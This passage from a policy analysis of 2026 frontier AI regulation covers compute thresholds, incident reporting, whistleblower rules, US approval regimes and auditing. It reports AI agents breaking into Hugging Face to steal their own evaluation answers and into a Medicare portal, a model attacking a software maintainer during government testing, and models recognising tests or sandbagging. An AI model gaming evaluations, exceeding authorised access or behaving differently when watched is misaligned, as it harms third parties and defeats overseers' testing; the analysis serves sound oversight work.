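| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office | European Commission |

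In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal would not have postponed the duties in the table.

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation in California and $300 million in the EU. The European Commission can also demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can only sue for the penalty, so the state relies much more on the company's fear of bad publicity.

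### China and South Korea

China regulates earlier in a product's life and focuses on different risks. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. The measures have no compute threshold and exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model used only by its developer's staff. A national safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

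South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the Western laws. It requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter to a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What a compute threshold measures

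A regulator can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and the active parameters are those it uses for a given piece of text. Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

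Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the European threshold, but 4% below the one in California and New York. The model would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but might not be covered by either state law. However, the state laws also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model exceeds the state threshold if the developer uses more than another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on these.

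A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require less than 10^25 a little over two years later. A model with that ability would then fall below even the European threshold, though it would be just as dangerous as the earlier model.

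Distillation speeds this up. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to write training data for a smaller "student", which gains much of the teacher's skill. Suppose the student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. Under the EU Act's recitals, compute used to make synthetic data also counts. If the 400-billion-parameter model above writes all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still just under the threshold.

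The thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when it runs, which improved models' results in AISI's hacking tests. Counting it would barely change the total. Writing a billion tokens while working on one hard problem would take the large model about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train it.

Revenue is the other trigger in the state laws. Officials can check it easily, and a revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the paperwork. But revenue has little to do with danger, since a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would stay below $500 million in revenue, however capable its models were. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying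 narrow* praises the choice of disclosure over approval before release, but also raises concerns about the definition of a frontier model.

Lawmakers care most about capability, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. But a capability trigger needs reliable tests, which nobody can run until the model exists. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the state's definitions. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Thresholds based on compute and revenue fit these criteria better than capability thresholds do.

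A law can use a compute threshold to determine which companies must test their models, then use the test results to determine which precautions those companies must take. Current laws already work roughly this way, except that in California and New York each company sets its own threshold for the test results. A compute threshold is good enough for determining who must test, as long as someone keeps lowering it. The European Commission can do that by delegated act, while California has to pass another law.

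### Compliance so far

There is little public evidence on SB 53, partly because of how the law works. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and has to rely on journalists, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

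The first dispute arose within weeks. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it did not believe this model could, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

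OpenAI may well have meant what it said. But the case shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write the rules they must obey, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a court could still find against a company that sincerely misread its own plan.

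A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53. Yet a multistate letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) said that an AI agent had broken in to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation, taking more than 17,000 actions over several days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

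A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reaches a similar view from the law's text. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category on deception could apply. LawAI thinks the breach may have met one or more elements of that category's definition, but is much less sure that it met the rest. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

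OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the breach, it said that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought that the change might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules would also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The official's testimony is a good reason to widen the law, whatever OpenAI's motives are.

### The Medicare breach

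A smaller incident shows the problem more clearly because the victim was a government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

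OpenAI waited about another month before it told the Australians. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made the breach public and, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), criticised OpenAI's response.

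OpenAI's email makes its conduct look better. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The Australian government was itself responsible for part of the delay after 10 September.

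SB 53 would almost certainly not have brought the news sooner. The breach falls outside all four categories of reportable incident because it injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and involved no known deception of OpenAI. If it had qualified, the company would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. For a breach discovered by 12 August, that means a report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to California officials. SB 53 lets them pass incident reports to the state's Legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments.

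The RAISE Act would have set a deadline of about 15 August if it had been in force and the incident had qualified. It also lets the New York office share reports with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include Australia. But the act defines an incident the same way California's law does, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The EU code is more likely to cover such a case, since it gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches that involve their models. It is debatable whether the code covers an internal model that attacks a computer outside Europe, and the report would have gone to Brussels.

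All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for the first 54 days, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference during that time, and a requirement to monitor agents while they work would have helped more.

The simplest way to fix the definition would be to make developers report any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's systems, whatever the damage, and notify the victim as well as the regulator. The obvious objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Ziosi and colleagues consider how to sort incident reports one of the main choices California has to make, and they also want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Anthropic found only four incidents of unauthorised access in its own hacking tests, which suggests that the number of reports might be manageable,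 although that is one company and one kind of test.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

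The rules on evidence favour the employee. Someone who sues over a dismissal has to show that protected reporting more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

The protection covers few people, however. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less useful when the conduct is dangerous but legal. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE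 Act)*. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive also covers contractors, former employees and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

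Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to an open letter from the three researchers, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

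The three probably count as covered employees if their work involved the risk of critical incidents, as Korbak's apparently did. But METR, a private nonprofit, isn't on SB 53's list of people employees may safely report to, so that part of the law doesn't protect what Korbak told it, even if all of it concerned a real danger. The law also requires OpenAI to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors. A state that wants such assessors to find problems has good reason to protect the employees who talk to them.

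The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also raised the same dangers with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove its account of the policy violations in court by clear and convincing evidence. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, and an employee who carelessly passes these on can deserve dismissal whatever the motive. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether the researchers were dismissed for raising concerns or for mishandling secrets of this kind. California's attorney general must produce a first report on whistleblower disclosures in January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous totals.

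## Government testing and approval before a model is released

Under the disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU, a company can release a frontier model without waiting for permission and publish its summary of the risks the same day. Officials learn about any problem afterwards, if at all. An approval regime keeps the model off the market until officials have tested it or at least had time to object. Bengio's licensing proposal would work this way. In 2026 the United States moved a long way towards such a regime, although Congress passed no law.

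### From notification to withdrawal

An approval regime begins when a developer notifies the regulator that it has trained, or is about to train, a model that may need review, for example because its training compute exceeds a threshold. To measure the model's abilities, the regulator's testers then need a version without safeguards and enough computing time for long tasks. With only the version meant for the public, they would see the model refuse requests but learn little about whether it could carry them out. To look for misalignment, they may also want to read the model's reasoning and its training records.

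AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, already run such tests, but only with the developers' consent. CAISI signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. AISI has similar arrangements, and neither body can punish a company that declines testing.

Testers need different methods for each danger. For hacking, they put the model in a simulated network and measure how much of an attack it completes, as AISI did with its corporate and industrial simulations. They can't ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so they compare its answers to laboratory questions with specialists' answers, or test whether novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help than without it. Loss of control is the hardest danger to test, because testers have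 to find out what a model would do as well as what it can do. They can check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but it is much harder to establish that it would never do so.

The regulator also needs a standard, set in advance, for which test results would stop a release. AISI does not set one. It gives its findings to the developer and the government, publishes some of them, and does not certify any model as safe. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress contained a partial standard. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, by developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. This defines the harm but not the test result that would predict it. Someone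 would still have to decide whether a model that finishes AISI's industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts poses a billion-dollar risk, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises the same problem with a federal plan that OpenAI published in June, which relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

An official uses the test results and the standard to decide whether to approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as releasing it only to vetted users. CAISI and AISI can advise on this decision but cannot make it. A company that thinks the official was wrong needs a way to appeal, normally to a court. Judges are used to checking whether an agency followed its own procedure but have little experience of deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model's commercial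 life.

Models need testing after release too, because developers update them and users find new ways to get around safeguards. Both institutes do this. In 2025 CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing its cooperation, because the models' weights are public. A full approval regime would also let the government withdraw a model that fails a later test.

### What drug and aircraft approval can teach

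Under a 1938 American law, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly sending the application back as incomplete. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now can't be sold until the FDA approves it, and its maker has to show that it is both safe and effective.

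Whether a model can be released by default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If the regulator can only object, a model that nobody has had time to examine goes on sale, whereas if it has to approve each release, the model waits, perhaps for months, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would more than quadruple in ten months.

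Drugs are also easier to test than frontier models in some respects. A company seeks approval to treat a particular disease with a fixed molecule, and the trials measure what happens to patients. A frontier model has no single purpose, its developer may change it every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools that the testers didn't anticipate.

Aircraft approval shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the company's own expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months,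 which was possible because the authorities knew where every 737 MAX was and could keep it from flying.

### The June order and the export controls

President Trump came to office promising to remove rules on AI. His position began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but decided not to hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

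The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The government's access comes before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

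The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It doesn't mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, is one of several bodies the lead agencies consult. This makes sense for a policy about hacking, but it gives the decision to an intelligence agency whose own work benefits from good hacking tools.

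One clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the clause "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but the order also creates the kind of benchmark a mandatory regime would need.

Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to remove them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to give Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez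 Faire Licensing*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now acts as a licensing authority because it sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets the model early, and decides when the public can have it. He accepts that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own. He also doubts that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in any useful sense, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

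People with very different politics reached the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted in early June that the order would create an involuntary approval regime said the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes proved it. BGR was less concerned and considered a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" even if some people dislike the 30 days. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

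Conner's label seems about right for June and July, when two leading developers could not fully release their best models until officials agreed. It is less clear how well the label describes a settled system, because the evidence covers only two companies and a few weeks. Conner also grants that another administration might have acted the same way on Mythos. His deeper complaint is about the process. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not tell whether officials imposed the export controls because of a danger, a grudge or both.

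The testing framework has made this harder to judge. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and the administration did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI can't test an American model before release if the US government forbids the developer to share it.

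### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's official word for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, where it adopted a charter and started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

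The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". These subjects go well beyond the June order's benchmark. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The task force is also working on the accord that AI chief executives signed in September. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

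No US federal statute requires a developer to get safety approval before releasing a model. The June order binds federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies. Export controls do bind companies, but they are meant to govern what leaves the country rather than to certify products as safe. In practice, a developer whose model is good at hacking talks to the government before launch and may wait for an answer. This would be hard to enforce against a company that refused and fought in court, but companies with a lot to lose from a dispute with the administration have complied.

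China comes closer to formal approval, with its security assessments before launch, while neither AISI nor the European Commission approves models beforehand.

### Three bills and a Senate negotiation

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to replace these arrangements with a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the terms that Senate negotiators discussed in September, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on a Reuters report.

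| | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Senate talks (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | The main point of dispute |
| What models must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | Federal approval | No binding federal safety standards | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
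| How the government stops a release | The commerce secretary can block it | It withholds approval | It can block dangerous models | It can block certain models, and the company can sue in federal court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Overridden |

Under MONITOR, as under American drug law since 1962, nothing can be released without approval. SAFE and FRONTIER are closer to the pre-1962 rule, because an official has to intervene to stop a release, although SAFE also requires models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

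#### Who tests and who can block

Verification organisations could build skills and staff faster than a government office, which has to hire at civil service salaries. But a company that chooses and pays its own verifier may choose a lenient one. In the July version of Trahan's bill, an under secretary would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would retain one to assess its precautions continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A licence that the government can revoke gives the verifier some reason to be strict. The 737 MAX is a warning for this approach and, to a lesser extent, for SAFE, since evaluators who work inside a company every day can also come to share its views. Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the Senate talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

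Support for a power to block models extends well beyond the sponsors of these bills. In July, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of the House proposed an AI "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Conner also wants a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Those conditions would have made the June export controls much easier to assess.

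A statute can also reduce the government's power to block a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. A law that lets officials block a model only after showing a particular kind of catastrophic risk may take away discretion they had under vaguer powers. Whether that is bad depends on how much one trusts the officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

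#### Models that only the developer uses

Requiring approval before release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so approval before public release would not have stopped it. SAFE addresses this gap most directly, by requiring tests before a developer deploys a model internally or sells it, while MONITOR's approval requirement concerns release.

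The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) took a middle course. It defined catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, with the same thresholds as the state laws. Large developers would have had to report such risks from internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could have cost about $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

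Internal use is difficult to regulate because it has no launch date. Engineers try out a model while it is still in training, and each new version differs a little from the last. If every version needed a full evaluation, testers would never finish, but if only the final version needs one, the company may already have relied on earlier ones for months. A regulator would probably have to base the requirement on the model's access, so that testing happens before anyone connects it to the internet or gives it control over other systems.

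#### When the powers would begin

Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but if AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times longer over those 18 months. The standards could be out of date when they took effect unless the regulator could revise them quickly.

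None of these bills is close to becoming law. The sponsors of SAFE published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and its only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy. The Senate negotiators looked closer to a deal in the autumn. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that their bill might arrive the following week, but that bill is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues discuss.

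### What happens to state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A LawAI commentary called it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of the pre-emption.

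The two representatives' next bill, the July version of FRONTIER, was narrower but would still have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Supporters wanted one set of rules instead of fifty different ones, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill covered companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, so it would include a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell and therefore falls below the revenue thresholds in the state laws.

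*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a bold bet" to replace working state laws with a federal one that might not survive court review. If a court struck down the federal rules, there might be no state laws to fall back on. The commentary also notes that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, even though it created a channel for employees to report incidents.

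In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate a letter asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also demanded mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. By December all three serious bills left stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

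A federal minimum that states can add to works well for disclosure, because a company can send much the same report to several states. It could work less well for approval. If California and New York each added their own licence, a developer might need one federal and two state approvals for the same model, and the slowest would in practice determine when it could be released nationwide. Congress could avoid this by reserving release decisions for the federal government and leaving state reporting and liability laws in place. This would pre-empt much less state law than the proposals Congress considered in 2026.

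### When models recognise the test

All these proposals rely on tests, which models increasingly recognise. A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that a model would do something dangerous in a share p of real situations, that it recognises a share r of tests and behaves perfectly in those, and that testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

(1 − p × (1 − r))^n

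A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests. If testers run 500 tests and the model recognises none of them, the chance of a clean result is less than 1%, so the testers will almost certainly notice the problem. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 61%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases and would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million real situations.

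In this invented example, the testers would need to run ten times as many tests of the same kind to make up for the model recognising 90% of them. Making the tests harder to tell apart from real work would help more, as would evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model acts when the developer's staff use it. Recognition is less of a problem for tests of ability than for tests of intention, because a model that completes an attack has shown that it can. But a model could still hide an ability by deliberately doing badly.

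### AISI's accident

Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes the episode as one of several warnings that had accumulated by early September, while the Senate was still in recess.

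AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, which suggests that it had not simply mistaken the target for part of the simulation. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it could judge the act correctly and still carry it out.

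In the replays, run by one of the world's best government testers, newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so the problem from the formula applies here, and it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

The accident shows that an approval law should regulate the testers. It doesn't show that governments should leave testing to companies, since Anthropic's own tests had also let models into real systems. The law could require testers to run the most dangerous tests on isolated networks, have someone watching who can stop the model at once, and notify any outsider whose systems it reaches. The drawback of isolation is that the missing outside connection is one more cue the model could use to detect that it is being tested. A regulator could have dangerous abilities measured in isolation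 and require safeguards to stay on whenever a test needs the open internet.

### Secrecy and the advantage to large companies

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers who knew them could train their models to pass, and a detailed hacking benchmark would be useful to hackers. These reasons don't justify hiding the rules. The FDA publishes how it reviews drugs while still protecting companies' trade secrets. The administration has classified its benchmark and also withheld the framework, so developers who aren't part of the discussions can't tell whether their models are covered, and outsiders can't check that officials treat competitors alike. Conner worries that a president could delay one company's model while clearing a model from a rival he has invested in.

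Established companies have an advantage even if officials are honest, because they can withstand months of delay and already know the people who make the decisions. Just Security, a law and policy site, suggests looking at how the June order gives power to industry and the White House together, not only at how it restricts industry. Early access is also an advantage, because a bank or software company on the list of trusted partners can use a strong model to find and fix its own weaknesses before the model is widely available, while competitors not on the list have to wait.

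The restrictions in 2026 fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, which doesn't fit a simple account of incumbents protecting themselves. A permanent regime, however, could give incumbents an advantage. High thresholds would exempt small firms at first, but a start-up that grew past the threshold would face a process designed for companies with large compliance departments. Public rules and a fixed deadline for the regulator would reduce this disadvantage, although a deadline also means that some models get less testing than they need.

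### Open-weight models

Approval matters most for an open-weight model, because a government can do little once the weights are published. When the Commerce Department acted against Mythos and Fable, Anthropic could withdraw them because they ran on computers under its control. If the company had published the weights, copies would have stayed on other people's machines and the order would have achieved very little.

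Open-weight models also need a stricter test than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can rely partly on filters and on staff who watch for misuse, but people who download a model's weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous thing a skilled user could turn it into. It could also require the developer to offer the model as a closed service for some months before releasing the weights. This would reveal many faults while the developer could still withdraw the model, but it would delay researchers and small companies that benefit from open models.

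The US Constitution may limit rules that require government approval before a model is released. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, a government block on expression before it happens, which courts rarely allow. They also think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If courts agreed about the weights, they would be more likely to uphold a licensing rule for open-weight models.

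An American approval regime would not directly bind a developer in China that publishes its model's weights. The US government could forbid American companies to host or use an unapproved model. This would constrain a legitimate business such as a bank, but criminals could ignore the ban and run the model from the published weights.

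## External auditors and legal liability

Under an approval regime, officials must judge whether a model is safe, but for many dangers nobody has a reliable way to do that. Governments can also make developers more careful without judging each model, by requiring outside auditors to check a company's precautions or by letting courts make the company pay when its precautions fail.

### What an auditor has to see

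To check the facts behind a developer's safety report, an AI auditor needs access to the model, the company's records and its staff. Financial auditors similarly compare a company's accounts with its bank statements and contracts, because the accounts alone would let them check the arithmetic but not whether the money existed.

Access to the model means being able to run it without safeguards and to retrain it. Retraining matters because a model that hides an ability in ordinary tests may reveal it after a little more training. The auditor can do all this on the company's computers, and probably should, because copying the weights elsewhere would create another opportunity to steal them.

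Internal logs record what a company's AI agents did in real work, so they are less likely to be distorted by models that recognise tests. But there are too many for auditors to read them all. An auditor who read a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 test transcripts would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing any of the three break-ins they contained. Auditors therefore need software that searches the whole record. They also need a way to check that the record is complete, because a fourth case was in transcripts Anthropic had overlooked.

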